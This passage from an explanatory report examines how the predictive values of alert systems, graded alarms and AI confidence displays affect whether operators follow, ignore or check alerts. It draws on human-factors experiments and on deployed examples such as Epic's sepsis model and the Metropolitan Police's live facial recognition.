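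The comparison groups vary just as much. Schuler's uninformed students received feedback after every trial, so they could estimate how often alerts and silences were right. Shaw's informed students had both feedback and accuracy figures, while his uninformed students had neither. The overall success rate was therefore compared with a much weaker baseline than the predictive values were. Even if the two statistics were equally useful, the overall success rate would look better.

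The base rate can also change the result. Half of Schuler's trials contained a threat, and the detector's PPV of 67% and NPV of 75% gave students no strong reason to treat alerts and silences differently. If only 1% of trials had contained a threat, the same detector would have had a PPV of 2% and an NPV of 99.7%, which would have given them one.

Finally, the studies measured different kinds of behaviour, and a change in one need not appear in another. In *Knowing When to Pass* (Elder et al., 2022), participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with advice from a more reliable AI, a less reliable one or none. Participants with the more reliable AI followed its advice not to bet more often, but were no more likely to follow its advice to bet. The payoffs encouraged risk-taking, so the AI was most useful for telling people when to pass. A researcher who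 recorded only compliance, meaning how often people followed advice to bet, would have concluded that a better AI made no difference to behaviour. The experiment varied the AI's reliability and not the statistic that described it, but a study of disclosure that recorded only one response could miss an effect in the same way. Dzindolet's participants rated their aid as a whole, and Bagheri and Jamieson's automation gave no alerts, so neither experiment can show whether a statistic affects responses to alerts and silences differently.

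## A separate probability for each alert

A PPV is an average over all of a detector's alerts. Alerts from readings barely above the threshold are often false, while those from readings far above it are usually real. An operator who knows only that 40% of alerts are real has no reason to treat the two kinds differently.

A graded alert, also called a likelihood alarm, restores some of the lost detail. The designer adds a second, higher threshold, so a reading between the two thresholds triggers a "caution" and a reading above both triggers a "warning". Each message has its own PPV. If the lower threshold stays where it was, the detector is silent in the same cases as before, so its NPV doesn't change.

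Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts, of which 40 are real. Grading splits them into 30 warnings, of which 24 (80%) are real, and 70 cautions, of which 16 (about 23%) are real. Suppose also that the penalty is 10 for a miss or a false alarm and 3 for a check, which always reveals the truth. Under the decision rule for alerts, the operator should ignore messages with a PPV below 30%, act on those above 70% and check the rest. The table shows her loss from each response, compared with perfect decisions.

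| Message | Real | PPV | Act on all | Ignore all | Check all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alert | 40 of 100 | 40% | 600 | 400 | **300** |
| Warning | 24 of 30 | 80% | **60** | 240 | 90 |
| Caution | 16 of 70 | 23% | 540 | **160** | 210 |

With plain alerts, she should check all 100 and lose 300. With graded alerts, she should act on every warning and ignore every caution, without checking any. This reduces her loss to 220, but she now misses 16 real events. If a miss were ten times as bad, she should check the cautions and still act on the warnings, for a total loss of 270. If a false alarm were also four times as bad, she should check every message, and the grades would make no difference, because they help only when they lead her to respond differently to warnings and cautions.

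Grades help an operator more if she can't check. With the original penalties, her best response to plain alerts would be to ignore them all, for a loss of 400. Graded alerts would still reduce the loss to 220.

The designer could instead keep a plain alert and raise its threshold to the level of a warning. That would suit an operator who ignores cautions anyway, but the detector would now be silent in the 70 cases that had produced cautions, and an operator who wanted to check those doubtful cases could no longer pick them out. If the detector had been silent in 900 other cases and missed 5 events among them, the chance of an event after silence would rise from 0.6% to 2.2%.

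### How people respond to the grades

In Schuler's meta-analysis of earlier experiments, people followed alerts without checking them more often when the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct, was higher. In a system with graded alerts, warnings have a higher PPV than cautions. If people treat each grade as a separate detector, they should follow warnings more often, and cautions less often, than alerts from a system with only one grade.

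Wiczorek and Manzey found this pattern in 2014. Their 60 participants did sums to order supplies for a simulated chemical plant while an alarm system checked a container of the product every eight seconds. Half had a plain alarm system and half a graded one, and half of each group could open a picture that showed whether the container was faulty. Both systems raised 68 alerts per 100 containers. The graded system divided these into 16 strong alerts, of which 14 were real, and 52 weak ones, with a message that the product was "possibly" out of range. Participants had learned how reliable the messages were from a practice block with feedback.

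| Message | Acted, when no check was possible | Acted without checking, when a check was possible | Checked, when possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alert | 67% | 1% | 92% |
| Strong alert | 99% | 63% | 37% |
| Weak alert | 31% | 1% | 92% |

A miss and a false alarm each lost participants two points, so those who couldn't check should have acted only on messages with a PPV above 50%. Thirty of the 100 containers were faulty, which means at most 44% of the plain alerts and 31% of the weak ones were real. Participants should have ignored both, but they acted on two-thirds of the plain alerts. With the graded system, they followed nearly all the strong alerts, as they should have, and fewer of the weak ones. They also made fewer wrong decisions.

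When participants could check, they made equally few wrong decisions with either system, but they completed more orders with the graded one, probably because they checked fewer of the strong alerts. These benefits came from how participants responded to alerts, but in the experiment by Du and colleagues, predictive values mainly saved students from checking when there was no alert. Dividing the alerts into grades wouldn't do that.

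The idea of a likelihood alarm goes back to Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), who tested one on a few participants. Their display graded silences as well as alerts. Wickens and Colcombe report in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* that the display had no effect on a simultaneous tracking task, and that it improved performance on the task with the alerts only when tracking was difficult.

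Wickens and Colcombe found no such benefit in two experiments published in 2007, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots kept a cursor on target while watching a cockpit display for aircraft that would come too close. A plain system signalled a conflict with a red border or a spoken "conflict conflict". A graded system added an amber border or "traffic traffic" for borderline cases. Overall, the pilots were no faster or more accurate at finding conflicts with the graded system. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7% higher with it. The second experiment used a lower alert threshold. In that experiment, the pilots detected conflicts less accurately with the graded system when tracking was difficult, which is when Sorkin and his co-authors had found a benefit.

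The grades in these experiments separated real alerts from false ones poorly. In the first experiment, 78% of plain alerts were real, compared with 81% of the graded system's top-level alerts. In the second, it was 72% and 71%. So a red border gave pilots no more certainty in the graded system than in the plain one. The amber alerts were right about half the time and covered aircraft passing three or four miles away, which pilots also found hardest to judge themselves. Pilots had to handle a few more alerts and learned little from the extra category. A graded system like Wiczorek and Manzey's, whose strong alerts were right 88% of the time, could have helped them.

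The pilots' responses to silence are another reason for caution. Wickens and Colcombe inferred reliance from how long pilots took to notice conflicts the system had missed. In the first experiment, the graded system seemed to make pilots rely more on silence, although there was a conflict in 28% of the cases where it gave no alert. In *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, Colcombe (2006) also found that three-level alerts didn't make up for the harm a lower alert threshold did to people's performance on other tasks.

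### Confidence shown with each recommendation

Many systems can calculate a probability for each case, so a designer can display that figure instead of two or three grades. Most experiments on such displays use decision aids that give advice on every case, so they show how people respond to a recommendation but not how they respond when a system gives no alert.

McGuirl and Sarter argued in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006) that an overall reliability figure makes it hard for operators to decide whether to follow a particular piece of advice. They studied pilots using an automated aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a continually updated graph of its confidence. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the pilots with the graph were less likely to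 follow wrong advice.

The aid was right in 89% of cases when its confidence was high and in only 25% when it was low. Many of the pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, which was usually the right decision but meant also rejecting the quarter of it that was correct. Few real aids would show such a large difference in accuracy between high-confidence and low-confidence advice.

The experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) used a smaller difference. In each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles, and an aid recommended one of them. The aid was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw whether it was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and they had learned that these labels meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time.

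The labels changed the students' behaviour. When the aid was only "somewhat" confident, students accepted less of its correct advice, rejected more of its wrong advice, took longer and reported a heavier workload, but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. Overall, students with the labels did no better than students without them on any measure of accuracy, speed, workload, trust or usability. The two labels were about equally common, so their opposite effects roughly cancelled out.

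The labels also couldn't have helped much. A student with no view of her own should have accepted every recommendation, whatever its label, because even advice that is right 60% of the time would be worth following. A label could help only a student who weighed it against her own assessment of the vehicles. If that assessment had a d′ of 1.5, her best possible accuracy under signal detection theory would be about 82% without the labels and 85% with them. Most people don't combine evidence perfectly, so the real gain would probably be smaller than three percentage points and hard to detect.

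Other experiments have also found no benefit. The 2024 paper describes two by Bartlett and McCarley, in which participants judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots. An aid expressed its certainty as a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1 or a percentage, and none of these helped participants use the aid better. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) used a simplified task about avoiding collisions at sea. Participants followed the aid more and performed better when they were told beforehand which features of the situation it took into account, but showing a confidence estimate beside each recommendation had no such benefit.

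In the 2024 experiment, students likewise used the aid more accurately when they could see how it had assessed each vehicle. Such an explanation can help people find a mistake that a low confidence figure would only lead them to suspect.

The lack of a second task, which the 2024 paper offers as a possible reason for its result, doesn't explain all of these differences. Wiczorek and Manzey's participants had a second task and benefited, but Wickens and Colcombe's pilots also had one and didn't benefit overall. Wickens and Colcombe describe a 2002 experiment in which St. John and Manes found that graded information improved accuracy in a visual search without a second task. A simpler explanation for some of the disagreement is that confidence helps when it separates right messages from wrong ones well enough to change the best response. It did so for McGuirl and Sarter's pilots and for Wiczorek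 and Manzey's participants, but not for the pilots with the amber alerts or for students choosing between vehicles.

People may also fail to benefit because they misjudge their own ability. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, point out that low AI confidence is a poor reason to overrule the AI if the person is even less likely to be right. They used each person's rules for similar cases to estimate how likely that person was to be right about a given case. They then used this estimate together with the AI's confidence in an experiment where 293 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some participants saw both figures, while for others the estimate determined how the AI's recommendation appeared. All these methods led to more appropriate trust than showing AI confidence alone, especially when the AI was wrong.

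### When 80% means 80%

A confidence figure is calibrated if it matches how often the system turns out to be right. Of all the alerts that a calibrated detector displays as 80%, about 80% are real. Nobody can tell from a single alert whether 80% was the correct figure, because the event is either there or not. Checking the figure requires collecting many alerts that displayed it and counting how many were real.

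Calibrated figures aren't necessarily useful. The detector with 40 real alerts in 100 could display "40%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, but the operator would learn no more than she would from its PPV. The figures also need to vary, with high probabilities for most real alerts and low ones for most false alerts.

A detector can also lose its calibration when it moves to a site with a different base rate, which changes its PPV too. Suppose the detector is calibrated at a site where 30% of cases contain an event and then moves to one where 1% do. If nothing else about the cases changes, the odds that any given reading reflects an event fall by a factor of about 42. An alert that displays 80% would then be correct only about 9% of the time.

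The new site may also have kinds of cases that were not in the model's training data. Harris, Capiola and colleagues explain in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* that traditional classifiers work as if their training data had included every category they will encounter. A model trained only on cats and dogs can therefore label a squirrel as a cat with high confidence. Newer models are designed to detect unfamiliar images and give lower confidence for them. In earlier work that Harris and colleagues cite, people made faster and better decisions with these models than with traditional ones.

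Their own experiment, published in 2025, asked 130 people to correct a model's labels on grids of 15 animal photographs. A green border meant the model's confidence was at least 80%, and a yellow border meant it was lower. Each grid contained five mistakes, all with yellow borders. For some participants the mistakes were mislabelled cats and dogs, and for others they were animals outside the model's training. The second group felt they understood the model better and responded faster, but they corrected fewer of the mistakes.

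A site can check whether a displayed 80% is right only by recording how such alerts turn out, including those that operators ignored. With 100 such alerts, the standard error of the share that prove correct is about 4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell 80% from 60%. With 20 alerts it is about 9 points, and 80% could easily be confused with 60%. A site with few alerts can therefore verify two broad grades sooner than a separate figure for every ten-point band.

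## What operators learn from experience without being told a statistic

An operator who finds out whether alerts were correct can estimate how often they are right, even if nobody gives her a figure. Schuler tested this in his experiment with 125 students. They did the drone task for 100 trials without being told how reliable the detector was, so they could learn this only from the feedback after each trial.

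### One detector at five base rates

Schuler divided the students into five groups of 25 and gave every group a detector with a hit rate of 80% and a correct-rejection rate of 60%. Only the base rate differed, ranging from 10% to 50%, which gave PPVs from 18% to 67%. The table shows how the students responded to alerts in the first and last 25 trials.

| Base rate | PPV | Followed blindly, first quarter | Followed blindly, last quarter | Ignored without checking, last quarter | Checked, last quarter |
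|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 26% | 6% | 36% | 59% |
| 20% | 33% | 32% | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| 30% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 5% | 65% |
| 40% | 57% | 30% | 53% | 7% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 34% | 54% | 2% | 44% |

In the first quarter, when each student heard only about 11 to 15 alerts, blind compliance was only weakly related to the PPV. By the last quarter, the higher a group's PPV, the higher its blind compliance. Blind compliance had fallen by 20 and 14 points in the two groups with the lowest PPVs and risen by 14 to 23 points in the other three.

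The hit rate can't explain these differences, because it was 80% in every group. The correct-rejection rate can't either, and the overall success rate varied only from 62% to 70%. The PPV varied far more, and it was easier to learn because each time students heard an alert, they soon found out whether there was a threat. To learn the hit rate, they would have had to remember how many of the trials with a threat had triggered an alert.

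The base rate rose along with the PPV, so the students may have responded partly to how common threats were. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Du and colleagues kept the base rate at 30% and their students also followed the stronger detector's alerts more often. Those students, however, had seen a statistic for the detector.

Schuler's significance tests again count each student four times, so the p-values are too small. But the 48-point gap between the lowest and highest PPV in the last quarter is more than five times its standard error, so the main result doesn't depend on those tests.

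Many students hardly adapted. In the last quarter, 45 of the 125 still checked at least 90% of alerts, compared with 59 in the first. Others settled on a different fixed response. Six of the 25 students with a PPV of 18% ignored at least 90% of alerts, while 15 of the 50 with a PPV of 57% or 67% followed at least 90% of them without checking.

Average trust barely changed between quarters, even though behaviour did. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey also found that people's response rates depended on how reliable they thought the alarms were, but couldn't show that trust linked the two.

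Responses to silence were less orderly.

| NPV | Relied blindly, first quarter | Relied blindly, last quarter | Checked, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 47% | 66% | 33% |
| 92% | 42% | 62% | 37% |
| 87% | 17% | 33% | 66% |
| 82% | 45% | 61% | 31% |
| 75% | 29% | 40% | 55% |

The students with an NPV of 87% relied on silence least, although two other groups had a lower NPV. Schuler suggests that the detector's performance seemed ambiguous to them, since about half its alerts were false. But 17 of these 25 students had already checked at least 90% of silences in the first quarter, when each had seen only about 12, so the group may have contained more cautious people.

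Blind reliance rose in all five groups, by 16 to 20 points where the NPV was 82% or higher and by 11 points where it was 75%. This is roughly the pattern to expect if students learned from the times the system gave no alert, but the differences are too small to show that they tracked the NPV closely.

The two groups with the least reliable alerts earned the most points, about 11.9 per trial in the last quarter compared with about 11 for the other groups. Schuler suggests that these students had come closer to the best strategy. They also had an easier task, because a student who never reported a threat would have been right in 90% of trials at a base rate of 10%, but in only half at a base rate of 50%. These students also lost fewer points for slow reports because they had fewer threats to report.

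### The cry-wolf effect

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people ignoring alerts or responding slowly to them after many false alarms. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, describe two early studies of how this effect depends on the PPV. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly responded quickly when the PPV was 39% or more, but slowly when it was 25%. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) used PPVs of 25%, 50% and 75%, and found that most participants ignored a larger share of alerts when the PPV was lower. Only about 10% responded to every alert at 75% or to none at 25%.

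Manzey and colleagues tested whether people would still ignore alerts if they could check them. In four experiments, 256 participants ordered supplies and inspected containers in the same simulated chemical plant as in the experiment on graded alerts. As in Schuler's experiment, the alarm system always had a hit rate of 80% and a correct-rejection rate of 60%. The researchers varied the base rate to produce PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

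Participants first practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer sounding after each wrong decision. They then estimated how many hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections the system had produced, and were usually close. So 100 cases with immediate feedback can be enough to learn all four counts roughly. But the experimenters then showed them the true counts, so their later behaviour wasn't based on experience alone.

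In the first experiment, 56 participants could not check the alerts. Of the 35 whose system had a PPV of 50% or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alerts in the second half. Of the 21 with a PPV of 70% or 90%, 16 acted on nearly every alert. Participants lost the same number of points for a miss as for a false alarm, so ignoring alerts that were mostly false was the best response.

In the second experiment, 80 other participants could check an alert by looking at an image of the container's heat distribution, which took about eight seconds. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Nobody with a PPV of 10% or 30% ignored more than 90% of alerts, and participants checked most alerts. They therefore made the right decision after 98% of alerts when the PPV was 10%. When it was 70%, they followed more alerts without checking and made the right decision after only 82%.

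All this checking took time from the other task. Where the PPV was 50% or less, participants completed about 61 orders, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. Wiczorek and Manzey also write in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* that ignoring alerts harms safety but checking all of them reduces productivity.

The third experiment lengthened each check to about 14 seconds, but participants checked only slightly less often. The fourth added another task, and the cry-wolf effect returned. With a PPV of 10%, participants ignored most alerts, and 3 of the 12 ignored more than 90%. Schuler's students also had to leave a demanding task to check, and those with PPVs of 18% and 33% eventually ignored about a third of alerts. Access to evidence therefore seems to prevent the cry-wolf effect only when people have time to use it.

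The participants in the second experiment were also more willing to risk a false alarm than a miss, even though each error lost them two points. With a PPV of 90%, they followed most alerts without checking and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm. With a PPV of 10%, they checked most alerts, although ignoring them would have carried the same 10% chance of error. Manzey and colleagues suggest that a miss may have felt more serious in a chemical plant, or that people may find it easier to excuse a mistake made by following a system than one made by ignoring it.

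### Do false alarms affect how people respond to silence?

Meyer, who introduced the distinction between compliance and reliance, proposed that false alarms mainly reduce compliance and misses mainly reduce reliance. If he is right, an operator who has heard many false alarms will still rely on the system when it gives no alert.

Dixon and Wickens (2006) found broadly what Meyer predicted. Their participants flew simulated missions while monitoring gauges with a detector that produced either five false alarms or five misses alongside ten system failures. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) got a different result when they compared a perfect detector with two that were 60% reliable, one that made only false alarms and one that made only misses. According to Schuler, misses affected only reliance, while false alarms affected both reliance and compliance. Participants whose detector gave false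 alarms did worse at tracking than those with no detector.

Schuler cites Rice's (2009) suggestion that false alarms have a wider effect because people notice them more. A false alarm interrupts the operator's work, but she may not notice a miss unless she happens to look.

Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign of such a spillover. When participants couldn't check, they almost always took no action if the system was silent. This held at NPVs of 98%, 93% and 86%, although the PPVs of these systems ranged from 10% to 50%. But a small effect of false alarms won't show when nearly everyone relies on silence, and Manzey and colleagues note that they didn't design the experiments to detect one.

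Schuler's results have a similar limitation. The students who had the most false alarms, 36 in 100 trials, relied most on the detector's silence, but their detector also had the highest NPV, because threats were rarest in their group. False alarms could therefore have made these students more wary of silence, even as the small number of misses reassured them.

The 2007 experiment is a better test because a detector whose only errors are false alarms has an NPV of 100%. If people rely on its silence less than on a perfect detector's, the false alarms must be the cause. This is the strongest evidence here that some spillover occurs, though it comes from a single task. An airport officer who hears five false alarms for every real one might likewise start opening bags that triggered no alarm, even though 99.9% of them are safe.

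Misses may also affect reliance more strongly than false alarms affect compliance. Schuler describes an experiment by Gérard and Manzey (2010) that covered the same range of predictive values as the four later experiments. Blind compliance fell by roughly 25% when the PPV dropped from 90% to 70%, and blind reliance on silence fell by as much when the NPV dropped only from 98% to 93%. Manzey and colleagues saw a similar change in their second experiment, where the same drop in NPV raised the share of silences that participants checked from almost none to about 40%. With the extra task, the share rose only to about 9%.

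These comparisons make people look more sensitive to misses partly because the changes are expressed in percentage points. A fall in NPV from 98% to 93% means that silence is wrong 7% of the time instead of 2%, more than three times as often. A fall in PPV from 90% to 70% also triples the share of wrong alerts. Measured by the relative increase in errors, people responded to the two changes about equally.

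### Results across 22 studies

Schuler conducted a meta-analysis to see whether these patterns hold more widely. He searched six digital libraries for work published between January 1996 and June 2021 and found 20,485 separate records. He kept experiments in which people did at least two tasks at once and had help with one of them from an imperfect yes-or-no detector. Twenty-two studies reported enough data to include in the analysis.

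Schuler then fitted straight lines to the results, using a multilevel model because some results came from the same article. The table shows the average change in each response when the relevant predictive value was 10 points higher.

| Response | Predictive value | Change for a 10-point rise | Results | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following an alert blindly | PPV | +7.4 points | 93 | 12 |
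| Checking an alert | PPV | −5.2 points | 21 | 3 |
| Relying blindly on silence | NPV | +8.9 points | 82 | 9 |
| Checking silence | NPV | −9.0 points | 20 | 2 |

Blind compliance rose with the PPV (a slope of 0.74) and blind reliance rose with the NPV (0.89), but the two slopes didn't differ significantly. Checking fell as either value rose. It seemed to fall more steeply for silence than for alerts, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08) and is based on very few articles.

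The lines in the meta-analysis may combine people who had worked out the reliability from experience with people who had been given a figure, because Schuler treated other differences between the experiments as noise. They show that behaviour follows the predictive values across many tasks, but not how people learned those values.

### The 70% threshold

Schuler's lines for blind compliance and checking cross at a PPV of about 70%. People check alerts more often than they follow them blindly below that point, and less often above it. For silence, the lines cross at an NPV of about 60%.

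Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies that compared people's performance with and without an automated aid. Performance improved as the aid became more reliable, and reliability explained 41% of the variation. Below about 70% reliability, people did worse with the aid than without it. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, cite this threshold as their reason for testing aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time.

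Schuler notes how close the two thresholds are, but they apply to different statistics. Schuler's is the PPV at which behaviour changes, while Wickens and Dixon's is the overall success rate at which an aid begins to improve performance. A detector can be well above one threshold and far below the other, as the airport scanner is, with an overall success rate of 95% and a PPV of 16%.

The break-even point must also depend on how accurate people are without help. An aid that is right 70% of the time could help someone who would be right 60% of the time alone, but could easily mislead someone who would be right 90% of the time. When events are rare, even a detector that never alerts can be right more than 70% of the time.

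Schuler's crossing points are uncertain because the two lines come largely from different experiments. Twelve articles provided data on blind compliance with alerts, but only three on checking them. For silence, nine articles provided data on blind compliance and two on checking.

The crossing point also moves with experience. In the first quarter of Schuler's own experiment, students in every group checked alerts more often than they followed them blindly, even with a PPV of 67%. By the last quarter, students with a PPV of 57% followed more alerts blindly than they checked. When the system was silent, students with an NPV of 75% still checked more often than they relied on the silence, even at the end of the experiment, although 75% is well above the supposed threshold of 60%.

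Workload also affects whether operators check alerts before following them. In a study by Manzey and colleagues, where the alerts had a PPV of 70%, participants checked most alerts when they had one other task but followed most without checking when they had two. A designer therefore can't assume that operators will follow alerts once the PPV passes 70%. A PPV above 70% also doesn't mean that they should, because the best response depends on the penalties for errors and for checking.

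### When experience is too limited to learn from

In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) offer an account of this kind of learning, using a computer model of people searching aerial images for a target. For each image, people chose between an automated assistant that was right 70% of the time and a human assistant that was always right but took five seconds longer.

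The model stores each experience as a combination of the situation, the choice and the outcome. For each new choice, it averages the outcomes of similar past experiences, giving more weight to recent or frequent ones because they are stronger in memory. Its estimate of the assistant's reliability was comparable to the ratings people gave after the same amount of experience.

If people learn in this way, a few recent false alarms can outweigh a long record of correct alerts. Failures may also count for more than successes. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to rate their trust in an aid after each of 40 memory problems. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than a correct one raised it, and lowered it further when the person's final answer was also wrong. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the person's own first answer had been wrong. Two people could therefore trust equally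 reliable advice to different degrees. The experiment did not measure whether people checked the advice.

People may also adjust slowly when a system improves. Schuler describes a maritime simulation by Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) in which an aid's reliability changed between 55% and 95%. Participants gradually used the aid more after an improvement, but cut back more sharply after a decline. Operators might therefore underuse an upgraded detector for some time if nobody tells them it has improved.

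All of these people found out quickly whether the system had been right. At work, what an operator finds out often depends on what she does. An officer who opens every bag that triggers an alarm will learn roughly how often alarms are real. If she never opens the other bags, she will see no misses, so bags that trigger no alarm will all seem safe to her, however many threats get through. An officer who ignores alarms won't find out if they become more reliable.

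Rare events make learning harder still. Suppose that only 0.1% of bags contain a threat and the scanner keeps its hit rate and correct-rejection rate of 95%. In 1,000 bags, an officer can expect:

- threats: 1,000 × 0.1% = 1
- real alarms: 1 × 95% = 0.95
- false alarms: 999 × 5% = about 50

The PPV is 0.95 / 50.9, or about 1.9%. Schuler's students met between 10 and 50 threats in 100 trials. This officer has a 39% chance of hearing no real alarms in 1,000 bags. She can expect one miss per 20,000 bags, and may never find out about it.

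She will soon learn that most alarms are false, but she can't decide from that alone whether to check them. With the penalties assumed for the airport, an alarm is worth checking if its PPV is above 1%. If all her first 51 alarms are false, the PPV could still plausibly be anything from zero to about 6%. She might reasonably conclude the alarms are worthless and stop opening the bags, when she should keep checking them.

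Her employer can learn much more by combining the records of many officers. If a hundred officers each screen 1,000 bags and open every bag that triggers an alarm, together they will get about 5,090 alarms, of which about 95 will be real. That is enough to estimate the PPV as 1.9%, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

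## Which statistics deployed AI alert systems report to users

Some hospitals and police forces already pool their records in this way and publish the results. But a nurse or police officer who receives an alert may see only a score or a possible match, and not how often such alerts are right.

### A hospital sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a model that predicts it. When Andrew Wong and other researchers tested the first version on admitted patients in 2021, it had a hit rate of 33% and a PPV of 12%. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) also cites these figures.

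Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to Epic's count in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that shows clinicians a new score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, and an alert when the score passes a threshold chosen by the health system. The description mentions no predictive value alongside the alert. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score isn't a probability. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, for example, 25% of patients whose score reached 37 developed sepsis.

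Epic told Wong and colleagues that the new version had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. AUROC, also called the C-statistic, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. It is useful for comparing models, but a nurse can't tell from it how likely an alert is to be right, because it doesn't depend on the alert threshold or the base rate.

The table shows Wong and colleagues' results for four US health systems and Tuttle and colleagues' results for Tufts Medicine in Boston. It counts each hospital visit once, however many alerts the patient triggered. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

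| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth | Tufts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.3% |
| Hit rate | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 62% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% | 88% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% | 14.5% |
| NPV | 98% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 98.5% |
| Patients flagged per sepsis case found | 8 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Overall success rate | 82% | 86% | 93% | 95% | 87% |
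| Success rate of a system that never alerts | 95.9% | 93.6% | 96.5% | 98.2% | 96.7% |

Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site to give a 60% hit rate, so the hospitals' real alerts may have had different rates. At all five sites, a system that never alerted would have had a higher overall success rate than the model, so a hospital that used this statistic to decide whether to keep its sepsis alert would turn the alert off.

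MetroHealth had the lowest base rate but a higher PPV than Michigan. Its correct-rejection rate was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan, so patients without sepsis were about four times as likely to trigger an alert at Michigan. The rate varied partly because the sites had different patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model has more difficulty with complex patients and with sepsis that begins after admission. Each site had also tuned the model to its own past patients, so the four sites weren't using exactly the same detector.

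Patients can differ as much within one health system. At Tufts, 0.7% of patients under 34 developed sepsis, compared with 7% of those over 69. The PPV was still higher for the younger group, at 23% against 14%. This is because, among patients without sepsis, the model raised false alarms for fewer than 1% of the younger group and about a third of the older group. A doctor who knew only the average PPV of 14.5% would take alerts about young patients less seriously than she should.

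The PPV also depends on the period it covers. The next table counts every score above the threshold as an alert and shows how many alerts the four systems produced for each alert that was followed by sepsis within the stated time.

| Sepsis begins | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 4 hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| At any later point in the stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

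At Michigan, the same alert has a PPV of about 13% for the whole stay and 1.4% for the next four hours. By the decision rule for alerts, a check that would catch sepsis at any point in the stay is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 8 times as bad as a check. If the check can only catch sepsis in the next four hours, a miss must be 69 times as bad. Wong and colleagues suggest using the longer period to choose patients for a watchlist, and having a nurse examine patients to separate true alerts from false ones. A display showing that 13% of alerts are real needs to specify that the figure is for the whole hospital stay.

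The NPV of 97–99% is less reassuring than it looks, because at Michigan the absence of an alert lowers a patient's chance of sepsis only from 4.1% to 2%. The results also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before they had a blood count, because the model can't give a reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and counting them as misses would lower the hit rate there from 60% to 42%.

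An alert may also be absent because someone has muted it. Wong and colleagues calculate that muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first would greatly reduce the number of alerts, although the PPV would stay low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the model's scores became little better than chance at telling which patients were about to develop sepsis. An early false alarm could mute a later, correct alert. A clinician who relies on the absence of an alert therefore needs to know whether the score is low, the alert is muted or the model has no score yet.

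Even these figures may overstate the model's accuracy. Both studies counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. Sepsis that nobody treated would therefore have counted as a correct rejection if there was no alert, making the absence of an alert look safer than it was. At Wong and colleagues' sites, clinicians could also see the alerts, so a false alarm that prompted a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics could have counted as a hit. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. It could not have occurred at Tufts, where clinicians didn't see the model's scores.

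### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. If the software finds a match, officers nearby receive an alert and decide whether to stop the person. The force published an annual report in October 2025. In the report's twelve months, Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) counts 962 arrests. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that the cameras scanned more than three million faces and that there were 10 false alerts. These counts give two very different error rates:

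- share of faces scanned: 10 / 3,000,000 = 0.0003%
- share of alerts: at most 10 / (962 + 10) = 1%

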